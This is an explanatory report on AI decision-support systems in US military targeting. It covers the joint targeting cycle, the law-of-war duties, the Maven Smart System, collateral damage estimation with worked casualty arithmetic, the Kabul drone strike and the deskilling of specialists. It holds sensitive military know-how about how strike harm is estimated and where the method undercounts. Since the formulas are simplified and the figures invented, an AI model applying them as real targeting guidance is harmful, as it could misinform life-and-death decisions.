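# Human expertise and deskilling in AI-supported military targeting

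## What do targeting specialists do, and what does AI now do for them?

Targeting is the part of military planning in which armed forces choose what to attack and how. It involves finding possible targets, checking that they are what they appear to be, ranking them, choosing weapons, predicting the harm to people nearby and, after the strike, assessing what it did. In the US military, much of this work is done by targeting specialists, who are trained to develop and check targets, match weapons to them or estimate the harm around them. They advise a commander, who decides what to strike and can consult a military lawyer.

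Since 2020 the US military has given a growing share of this work to AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets, priorities or options. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds. People still make the formal decision, so a person remains responsible for the strike, but it is less clear whether that person could catch a bad recommendation. One proposed safeguard is to keep experienced specialists on the staff. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what the specialists do.

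### One target from start to finish

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual, divides targeting into a six-phase cycle, and staff may run some phases at the same time. In an invented example, analysts suspect that a fuel depot on the edge of a town is supplying an enemy armoured brigade.

The cycle starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. The commander sets and ranks objectives, such as keeping the brigade from moving for a week, and decides who may approve each kind of target. Without such an objective, there is no reason to choose the depot over a bridge.

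Target development comes next. Intelligence analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system before they study the depot. They estimate how much of the brigade's fuel passes through the site, how long its loss would take to affect the front, and how soon the enemy could repair the damage or draw on reserves. Doctrine lists ten factors of this kind, four for how critical a target is and six for how vulnerable it is. The analysts collect their findings in an electronic target folder, and a certified analyst measures the exact coordinates at which a weapon should arrive.

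Two checks follow. In vetting, the intelligence agencies review whether the depot is what the folder describes. This check is optional, and doctrine reserves it for targets that have a high risk of misidentification or may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander does not have to follow their finding. In validation, a board confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A validated depot goes on a target list. If one of the force's components (air, land or sea) nominates it, it is weighed against other targets for a place on the ranked list that goes to the commander.

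The third phase matches weapons to the target. Specialists called weaponeers calculate which weapon, and how many of it, would do the desired damage. Their models account for the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle of the attack. The choice also depends on the commander's aim, because putting a building out of use for a few days takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. Trained and certified staff then carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), the standard procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. If there are flats beside the depot's fence, a smaller bomb may lower the estimate but fail to destroy the tanks, so the weapon and the estimate have to be worked out together. When the expected harm passes a threshold set for the theatre of war, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

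In the fourth phase, targeting staff assemble a file that describes the depot, the weapons that would work against it, the predicted collateral damage, and the odds that the aircraft and weapon will reach it. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the selection. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list. Units then plan and carry out the mission, and they must still positively identify the target and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Finally, in combat assessment, analysts examine the damage to the depot, the performance of the weapon and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

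The planned version of this process takes about 72 hours for air strikes, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Unexpected targets go through a faster procedure called dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same standards of care apply in principle, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may have less detail about these targets before attacking them.

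The courses that qualify people for the technical steps are short. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course* (2026) and *Joint Targeting Weaponeering Applications Course* (2026) each last five training days. Students generally already work in operations, intelligence or targeting, and the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin's *Sustaining the Targeting Enterprise* lists further certification for particular theatres. Even with that background and certification, most of the difference between a new estimator and a good one probably comes from doing the work, so it matters whether people or AI do it from now on.

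### The legal duties

Three duties in the law of war shape the whole cycle.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects as such. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change. Soldiers who occupy a school turn it into a military objective, but it may be protected again after they leave, so a correct identification can become outdated while the target is still on a list.

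The legal duty of precaution requires armed forces to take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack if the facts turn out to be wrong. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, treat the targeting cycle as the process through which armed forces carry out this duty. On that view, changing how staff check targets also changes how they meet the duty.

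Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Judging whether the harm would be excessive is easy to confuse with collateral damage estimation (CDE), which only predicts the harm. The estimate doesn't measure the military value of, for example, leaving a brigade without fuel for a week, or establish how many civilian deaths would be too many for that gain. Doctrine therefore rules out deciding proportionality by casualty figures alone.

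The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision-support software. In its observations on the report, the ICRC holds that people, not programs, must make these legal determinations, though they may use software to inform themselves. It also sees a possible benefit, since commanders must assess information from all available sources and software can help them get through more of it.

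### Where the software comes in

Targeting already used computers, but the kind of software has changed. The 2018 doctrine classed targeting automation as decision support and urged commanders to automate steps where they could, while keeping up careful analysis. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts older rule-based tools with systems that learn from data. A rule-based tool might compute an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always gives the same output for the same input. A learning system finds statistical patterns in large datasets, and users often cannot follow how it got from input to output. The researchers are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which it sometimes weakens.

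Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system as one that takes in many kinds of data, generates insights for particular users, lets them build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares information, and connects directly to other military systems. Maven does most of this for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

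Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around whatever they recognise as a possible target, such as a group of tanker trucks at a fuel depot. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Some ordinary units already use such tools routinely. The Kentucky National Guard, for example, describes an artillery brigade using Maven in its daily work to scan for and identify enemy systems.

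Maven then puts the detection on a single map with everything else known about the area. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that before such tools staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is even roughly right, the best argument for the software is that it could give specialists more time to exercise judgement. The manual process also had its own errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners building target lists in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggled to keep consistent. They consider the resulting version mix-ups a risk to civilians and friendly troops.

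Once a user selects the depot as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. This is only part of a weaponeer's work, because the ranking does not establish which bomb would destroy the tanks and spare the flats. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can replace planners' judgement on that question, though it can assemble the facts they need. CSIS's list of Maven's baseline capabilities, taken from Palantir's documents, includes target management and planning but not CDE, though the list is not exhaustive.

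Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. After a person approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and the firing order to an artillery unit automatically.

Other armed forces may have taken AI further into the early phases of targeting. Dorsey and Bo examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and conclude that the software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can reduce or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. The US system Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS puts the current figure at roughly 80,000. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran, although the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on its performance.

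### Twenty people and two thousand

Almost every account of Maven includes the claim that 20 people with the software can do what took 2,000 in 2003. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a policy brief on how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The brief makes the narrower claim that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

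Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The comparison between the corps's cell and the 2003 cell is about efficiency, and it includes no figures for how many targets either cell processed, how many it got wrong, or how much harm its strikes did or would have done to civilians. The corps was also firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was at war.

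Later accounts describe the result more loosely. CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022 and write that 20 people accomplished the work of 2,000. That is a bigger claim, because a small team can match a large one's output in an exercise without doing everything the large one did. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions with no loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but the figures it gives measure only speed and productivity. They include an anonymous official's estimate that language models add a fivefold gain in speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision.

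The comparison is still useful. Taken at face value, it means that an army could run a targeting cell with one hundredth of the staff. But it doesn't show whether the 1,980 people no longer needed were moving data between screens or checking whether targets were real, and that distinction matters most for whether expertise survives.

### How reliance and skill go wrong

People can misuse good advice as well as bad, and they can lose skills in more than one way. The terms below distinguish these problems.

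| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or missing what the system did not flag | An analyst accepts the label "military fuel depot" although the trucks in the image are plainly civilian |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is correct or better than the alternative | After one false alarm, an analyst ignores the software's correct warning that a clinic has opened next door |
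| Deskilling | Loss of ability in a person or workforce because a tool now does the work that built and maintained it | After years of letting software search imagery, a targeting cell can no longer search it well unaided |
| Skill decay | Decline of a learned skill through lack of practice, whatever the cause | An estimator comes back from two years in a recruiting office and fumbles a routine estimate |
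| Failure to acquire skill | Newcomers never learning a task because a tool did it from the start | A new analyst has confirmed hundreds of software labels but has never built a target folder from raw intelligence |

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the software's advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Training people to distrust the software would only replace automation bias (trusting it too much) with algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). The ICRC adds that automation bias can be worst when the output matches what the user already expected. This is a problem in targeting because an analyst has usually been looking for a particular kind of target, such as a fuel depot, before the software suggests one.

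A workforce can also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it, when veterans retire and their replacements have only ever worked with the tool. Keeping the veterans on would postpone that loss but would not train their successors.

### What a reviewer needs

In this report, effective human judgement means a reviewer's practical ability to notice a wrong recommendation and stop or change it. This requires skill, information, time and authority. The ICRC similarly calls for users who can understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, deliberate for long enough, and disregard it when they should.

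This report tests the claim that keeping experienced targeting specialists preserves this kind of judgement over what AI recommends. If the enemy brigade had left the depot a month ago, the site might now supply the town's bakeries and the generators at its hospital. Trucks would still come and go, so the software would still label it a military fuel depot and rank it near the top of the list.

An unskilled reviewer looks at the trucks and sees what the label has led them to expect. An expert might notice that the tankers are civilian and that the guards have left, but only if they have recent images and a way to find out what the label is based on, not just a yellow box and a name.

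Specialists can run out of time to assess a target even when the evidence is available. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, with one person per decision and no other duties, each decision would get 72 seconds. That is very little time to find out who buys fuel from a depot, though it may be plenty for a tank in an open field.

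Authority is the easiest of the four to overlook. An estimator who sees the mistake can only advise the commander, and that advice, like vetting by the intelligence agencies, is not binding. If a board has already validated the target and the aircraft are on their way, a junior specialist may have no practical way to delay the strike.

The claim therefore fails if any of the four conditions is missing, however good the specialist. As a hypothetical example, if each condition held in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 66 percent (0.9⁴). If the reviewers' skill were perfect and nothing else changed, that figure would rise only to about 73 percent.

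The four are not independent, which may help the case for retaining specialists. An experienced specialist is likely to know which image to ask for, to need less time with it, and to have the standing to make a colonel wait. But if a headquarters keeps its specialists and gives them more cases to review and less information on each, much of their expertise goes unused.

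## How is collateral damage estimated, and how good are the estimates?

Before a commander can weigh the value of destroying the fuel depot against the harm to people in the flats beside it, someone has to estimate that harm. The fullest public account of how US forces do this is a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). Some details may have changed since then, because Defense Daily reports that there is a later edition, C, which is classified.

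Collateral damage estimation relies mostly on a series of measured distances, followed where necessary by a short multiplication. The distances come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics models. The multiplication depends on assumptions about where people are, which are much harder to test. Both steps also assume that intelligence analysts have identified the target correctly, and the worst errors seem to occur when they haven't.

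### Five questions and a list

Staff must answer five questions before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as toxic chemicals within reach of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
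5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

In the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the method, the first question is whether "I" can identify the object. The Joint Chiefs reworded it in 2015 to reflect that identification is not primarily the estimator's job. The estimator now confirms that someone else has identified the object, and stops if nobody has. This division of labour is sensible because intelligence analysts usually know the target better, but it also means that any mistake they make carries over into the estimate.

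Answering the second question starts with the no-strike list. Each regional command builds its list from an intelligence database in which every facility has a code for its function. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. A second category covers homes, markets, stadiums, public utilities and food stores. The flats beside the depot are in the second category.

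Searching the database by code produces only a rudimentary list, which staff must check and extend. Estimators must also search recent imagery for protected buildings the list missed. If someone coded a clinic as a warehouse years ago, the search won't find it, and an analyst has to recognize it from signs in the imagery, such as ambulances.

When a school becomes a lawful target because soldiers have occupied it, staff add a second, hostile code to its record and move it from the no-strike list to a target list. If the school shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, the Joint Chiefs advise commands to have the protected entry removed from the database. Intelligence centres are supposed to keep reviewing the site, but once the entry is gone, the safety of returning pupils depends on someone noticing that they are back.

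### From a circle to a casualty count

The basic tool is the collateral effects radius, the distance from an aim point, or from the edge of a target, within which a weapon poses more than an accepted level of risk. It combines the reach of the warhead's main effect with the likely error in hitting the target.

The estimated danger radius is the distance at which fragments are dangerous plus an allowance for error, which has two parts. Delivery error is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which 90 percent of weapons should land. Target location error is how far the target's true position may be from its recorded coordinates, with 90 percent confidence. The method combines the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With invented errors of 6 and 8 metres, the total is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres. If fragments were dangerous out to 190 metres, the radius would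 be about 200 metres. The real figures are in password-protected tables on a classified network, so outsiders can't recompute an actual estimate.

Analysts draw this radius around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. If they find any, the estimate is "high", which at first means only that they must go on to the next level. There are five levels, and the restrictions on the attack generally increase with each one.

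| Level | What the analyst uses | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius covering almost every conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius among guided weapons | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead and fuze setting, or a warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The radius for blast damage to nearby buildings | Usually a warhead set to explode underground or inside the target |
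| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | An attack at the hours when the estimate is within the limit |

Some targets must go to Level 5 whatever the distances, including dual-use facilities, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and sites where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At Levels 1 to 3, the standard is a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and changes the standard to less than 1 percent structural damage from blast. A chart in the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing leaves out this uncertainty and has "no" under casualties for each of the first four levels. A commander who had seen only the chart could have far more confidence in an estimate than the method justifies.

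### A worked example

Suppose specialists have tried smaller bombs and other aim points, but half of a block of flats still lies inside the Level 4 radius. The block is 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, with four floors, so it has 20,000 square feet of floor space. The affected area is therefore 10,000 square feet.

The analyst then looks up how many people a building of this type usually holds. Each regional command has a table of population densities for day, night and special events. In this invented case, the table gives 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 8 by night.

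Finally, the analyst chooses a casualty factor. The method has only two, 1.0 and 0.25. For people indoors, the lower one applies if the building touches only the outer half of the radius, as this one does. The formula is:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The estimate is 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 5 by day and 10 × 8 × 0.25 = 20 by night. For simplicity, the example leaves out anyone inside the depot.

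The result is compared with the noncombatant casualty cutoff value set in the operation's rules of engagement. If the cutoff is 10, the target counts as "low" with the restriction "day attack only". If the estimate were above 10 at every hour, the target would be "high", and the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it.

The daytime density is based on the assumption that most residents are out at work or school. That assumption would be wrong if the fighting had closed workplaces and schools and residents were at home all day.

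| Situation | Calculation | Estimate | Against a cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, most residents out | 10 × 2 × 0.25 | 5 | Within the limit |
| Night, residents at home | 10 × 8 × 0.25 | 20 | Over the limit |
| Day, residents at home after all | 10 × 8 × 0.25 | 20 | Over the limit |
| Day, most residents out, but one corner of the block in the inner half of the radius | 10 × 2 × 1.0 | 20 | Over the limit |

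With the wrong assumption, a commander in the region approves a daylight attack expecting 5 casualties when the method should have predicted 20. The correct assumption would have put the estimate over the limit by day and by night, so the decision would have had to be made in Washington. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because it is correct in both cases.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. If any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius, the higher factor applies to the whole affected area. Moving the aim point a few feet could therefore cut the estimate from 20 to 5, though the danger to the residents would hardly change. Moving the aim point is a legitimate way to reduce harm, and the Joint Chiefs authorise it, but an estimator should be suspicious of a plan that barely gets under the cutoff.

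The cutoff is a policy choice. If the Secretary of Defense raised it from 10 to 20, the night attack would also be rated "low", even though just as many people would be asleep in the flats.

### What the arithmetic leaves to the estimator

The Joint Chiefs designed the method to be simple and repeatable, with or without software. Looking up a radius, measuring a distance and multiplying three numbers are routine tasks. Experience matters more in choosing the numbers and recognizing when they are unreliable.

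One such choice is how to classify a building's function. A block of flats can look much like an office from above, but offices are full by day and flats by night. The depot's function matters even more, because if it also supplies the town, it is a dual-use target, and the estimator must count everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. The casualty factor is then 1.0, so with 30 people at work in the affected part of the depot, the daytime estimate rises from 5 to 35.

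Imagery can also be out of date. Images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though the force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. In the earlier example, the enemy brigade left the depot a month ago, so a picture taken 60 days ago would meet the rule and still show its trucks. Staff are supposed to confirm the target's identity again before the attack, so meeting the imagery rule doesn't excuse the mistake. But a new analyst may assume that an image that meets the rule still shows what the town is like now. An experienced analyst is more likely to ask what has happened there since it was taken.

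Estimates also depend on what the military calls patterns of life, meaning where people go and when. The population tables reflect general habits, and commands may replace the figures with better local knowledge. If residents slept on their roofs in hot weather, for example, the night-time headcount might be right, but the assumption that walls protect them would be wrong.

This can change the choice of weapon as well as the estimate. If a bomb explodes underground, the earth absorbs most of its fragments, though the explosion throws up debris. A bomb that explodes in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outside, so a fuze chosen to protect people in their bedrooms could increase the danger to people on the roof.

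Estimators also need to know what the method leaves out. The Joint Chiefs exclude weapon malfunctions, unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, and secondary explosions, such as those from fuel tanks. In an attack on a fuel depot, those explosions could matter more than everything in the formula. A separate check for uncontrollable fires and toxic releases may bring in other specialists, but the estimate still won't include the blast from exploding tanks.

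The tables also generally assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the danger can reach much further on flat, open land. An estimator could fill in every box correctly and report only the number, but a good one would also tell the commander about such differences.

In fast-moving operations, when a target may soon escape, an aircrew, a forward observer or the controller directing the aircraft can make a quick "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. They want at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the strike, but that analyst may not be the person making the estimate. The people who make these estimates may therefore not be specialists, and they often have the least information about who is nearby.

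### What training and certification measure

Before becoming certified, estimators qualify by completing an accredited course and passing two exams, one on applying the method and one on policy. The 2009 briefing outlines a 40-hour course that includes 4 hours on casualty estimation, 8 on practical exercises, and 4 on software that already automated parts of the process.

Graduates earn certification in the unit where they will work. A new estimator must show that they can use the local tools and estimate accurately while supervised by a certified analyst. Those who support a regional command must also learn its targeting policies and rules of engagement. Anyone who goes 12 months without making an estimate has to recertify, so the Joint Chiefs evidently expect the skill to fade.

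These standards ensure that analysts know the procedure and have used it recently, but they don't require anyone to compare an analyst's past estimates with the damage the strikes caused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's original *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set up a central database that recorded analysts' names, ranks, training dates and exam scores, but not how accurate their estimates were.

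Experience alone is a weaker reason to rely on estimators who never learn how accurate their estimates were. Someone who has worked through hundreds of targets has had plenty of practice with the procedure, but if nobody tells them how many people were in the buildings, they may go on making the same wrong assumption for years. Some units may give this feedback informally. Armed forces that want to keep experienced estimators for their judgement should make sure those estimators find out when they were wrong.

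### How often are the estimates right?

The physical side of the method tends to be cautious. The method rounds the radii up and, for guided weapons, usually assumes the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. It should therefore tend to overstate how far the danger reaches if a bomb works as designed and hits the right place.

The method for estimating collateral damage assumes that weapons' guidance systems work, so it would not anticipate the effects of jamming. A Defense Department official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* warned that Chinese jamming could cause weapons meant for military targets to hit civilians.

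The casualty estimate has no comparable margin. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody can predict precisely who will be there, and insist that staff never present the estimate as an exact casualty count. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon maintains the process is rigorous and says it updates the method using data on weapons and strikes. This gives some reassurance about the procedure, but it doesn't establish how often an estimate of 5 casualties is followed by 5, or by 20.

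Defense Daily also reports an argument for recalibrating the method against actual results, because correcting estimates that are too high would free commanders to attack without a false concern about civilians, and correcting those that are too low would reveal a danger that commanders had missed. Caution can delay attacks. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blames rules that required certainty of no collateral damage for some targets.

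A method that is right on average could still understate the harm from the strikes that go ahead. Suppose that each of 100 possible strikes would cause 12 casualties, and that analysts estimate 8 for half of them and 16 for the other half. The average estimate is correct. If commanders carry out only the strikes with estimates below 10, they carry out 50 strikes, expecting 400 casualties but causing 600, because every strike below the cutoff had an estimate that was too low. A fair test of the method would therefore have to examine completed strikes separately from the full set of estimates.

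The most useful official evidence is a footnote to the 2015 instruction. It cites feedback from operations that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The footnote gives no numbers and comes from an institution with some interest in defending its own method. Still, it is attached to the first of the five questions, which the instruction had just reworded to make clear that identification was mainly someone else's job.

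### The Kabul strike

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how this can happen. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where the US was evacuating people. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla.

They followed one such car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. The people watching took his stops and the containers he loaded as signs of a bomb plot. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, they fired a missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

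The Pentagon at first defended the strike, saying it had stopped an imminent attack. Reporters at The New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews, and found that he had been giving colleagues lifts and filling containers with water. On 17 September, the Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake and that all ten people killed were civilians.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. The people carrying out the strike missed the child, which Said thought was easy to do in real time.

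The first of two separate failures here was mistaking an aid worker for a bomber, which no collateral damage estimate could have corrected. The method counts the civilians around a target but not the target itself, so even an otherwise perfect estimate would have undercounted civilian deaths by at least one.

The second failure was not noticing the children. This failure is closer to the estimator's work, but better arithmetic would not have helped, because the method leaves out people who appear briefly and unpredictably, such as a family coming out to meet a car, unless someone sees them or knows to expect them.

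Kabul is a single case, and it became well known because reporters could reach the site and find witnesses, so it can't show how common such errors are. It does fit the Joint Chiefs' footnote, and it casts some doubt on the idea that skilled people with enough time will catch a mistake. The team had eight hours but seems to have lacked someone whose job was to argue that the driver was innocent. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike.

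Kabul is a useful baseline because what went wrong there can be explained without an AI recommendation. Human targeting already had serious problems with identification before the current generation of AI tools. Software that improved identification could save lives even if it made some mistakes of its own.

### What a software check could add

Palantir offers a tool called the Collateral Concern Check for part of this problem. The account that follows comes from the company's engineers, who demonstrated the tool at an exhibition in Washington and described it to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

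The tool searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may be. It always searches the global no-strike list. Users choose the search radius, any other data to include, and how many checks a target must pass.

The extra data could be the main benefit. The company acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date, and suggests adding mobile phone locations and recent photographs and videos from social media or aid groups. Optional AI tools can go through reports, images and videos that staff would struggle to search by hand. They can also flag people who are only passing through an area, whom the standard method largely ignores. Users accept or reject each detection before it enters the check.

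If this works as described, it would help with two known weaknesses of the method. In the example of the flats, an aid group's report that families were staying home all day could prompt the estimator to replace the daytime density. A person might not have found the report in time.

Neither the engineers nor the magazine gives figures for how many civilians the tool detects or misses. Phone data will undercount small children, people without phones and everyone in a town where the network is down. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean that nobody is there, or that the people there have left no digital trace. Telling these apart takes local knowledge, and people may find it harder to keep doubting the data when the screen shows that a target has passed every check.

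The tool could help with misidentification by showing that a supposed military site is on a list of civilian facilities. It would help less in a case like Kabul, where people misinterpreted what a man was doing. It might have helped with the children there, if a detector had spotted them and someone had been free to act on the warning within two minutes.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, sees potential in such tools. She suggests AI could also model damage to essential infrastructure and take better account of local building materials. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to understand who lives around a target.

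### When the number replaces the judgement

A better estimate would still not settle whether an attack is proportionate, and the cutoff determines only who decides whether to attack. In the worked example, the daytime attack's estimate of 5 is within the cutoff. But if the enemy brigade has plenty of fuel elsewhere, destroying the depot might delay it by only an hour, and five civilian casualties could well be excessive for that. The night attack's estimate of 20 is over the cutoff, but the attack might be lawful if losing the fuel would stop an assault on a city.

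Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that commanders may lose sight of this difference. Given a fixed number, they may treat any harm below it as acceptable in advance, although the law requires a judgement about each attack. They may also anchor on an early estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives. Dorsey expects AI to make both problems worse by producing more estimates, faster, and presenting them as the result of statistical optimisation, so that commanders could end up approving a calculation without judging the attack themselves.

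A later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), traces this reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War. It also stresses that armed forces must take every available precaution before and during any assessment of proportionality. On this view, they must keep looking for a smaller bomb or a better time to strike even when the estimate is below the cutoff.

The 2015 instruction offers some support for Dorsey's concern. Its fifth question is whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. When the Joint Chiefs repeat the question in their explanation of Level 5, they leave out the part about excessive harm. The worksheet has columns for floor area, population density and the casualty factor, but none for military advantage. Elsewhere the Joint Chiefs state clearly that the estimate is only one input to the commander's decision, but someone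 working quickly from the form could easily miss that.

The main reply is that commanders without a number might think less about civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that a cutoff, or something like it, is a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what level of civilian casualties is acceptable in a theatre. The Joint Chiefs add that a common method gives commanders at every level the same basis for a decision. The method also leaves investigators a numerical estimate to compare with what happened, which is much more useful to them than a commander's recollection that the risk seemed acceptable.

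US doctrine dropped the cutoff value in 2018, according to Defense Daily, but under that year's targeting manual, decisions still go to a higher level of command when expected harm passes a threshold, so the underlying disagreement remains. Both sides could be right, since Dorsey's argument is strongest for a commander who has a number on the screen and little time, and Holewinski's is strongest for the planning before a campaign. Measuring the effect of an estimate would require comparing how commanders decide the same case with and without one, and neither offers that evidence.

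A commander or pilot may have to weigh things that a casualty estimate doesn't cover, such as whether the troops under fire can wait for a better-suited weapon. In Afghanistan in 2010, Houston Cantwell, now a retired general, was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings in self-defence, but he and his wingman held back because their 500-pound bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings too. The enemy fire was doing little damage, and a gunship better suited to the job arrived 15 minutes later.

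## Do people lose skills when a tool does the work?

Cantwell held back his bombs because he had learned to weigh things that no estimate covers. Estimators also learn largely on the job when to distrust a population figure or an old image. AI decision-support systems now do part of that job, so people may lose the skills they built by doing it.

Skills clearly fade when people stop using them. It is much less certain that experts lose skill by working alongside AI. One team found that doctors did worse without their AI tool three months after getting it, while two other teams found no decline. There is better evidence that beginners learn less when a tool gives them the answer. None of these findings come from studies of targeting.

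### Three routes to deskilling

Trained people can get out of practice. After three years of approving the software's figures, an estimator who had spent ten years working out how many people live in a block of flats may be slower to see that a figure is wrong.

Recruits who arrive after the software may never learn to do the job by hand. They have no earlier skill to lose, so testing them before and after they use the tool would show no decline. The gap would appear only in a comparison with people who learned that way.

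An organisation can also lose the people who teach and set standards. A certified analyst supervises new US estimators as they make their first estimates. Once everyone who learned without the software has retired, the supervisors will also have learned with it and may not know what a good unaided estimate looks like.

Experts can end up teaching less even while they still work alongside beginners. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers. Twelve described taking questions about how to write something or which tool to use to AI instead of senior colleagues. The juniors still asked those colleagues about project conventions, business rules and the overall design of the software. That may be a better use of senior colleagues' time, but simple questions also let an expert discover what a beginner has misunderstood. Most of the juniors thought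 they learned less deeply with AI, though interviews can't establish whether they became worse developers.

Institutions may be able to keep some standards after individuals leave. Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to go to war, suggests that audit trails, organisational culture and links with other agencies could limit deskilling, but offers this as a question for research.

Keeping experienced specialists on staff, by itself, only retains people who can teach. Those specialists will still get out of practice if all they do is approve the software's output, and newcomers will benefit only if the specialists have time to teach them.

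### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft that largely ran themselves. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Those moments are rare and demand more skill than the routine work did, but the operator no longer gets the practice that the routine work provided.

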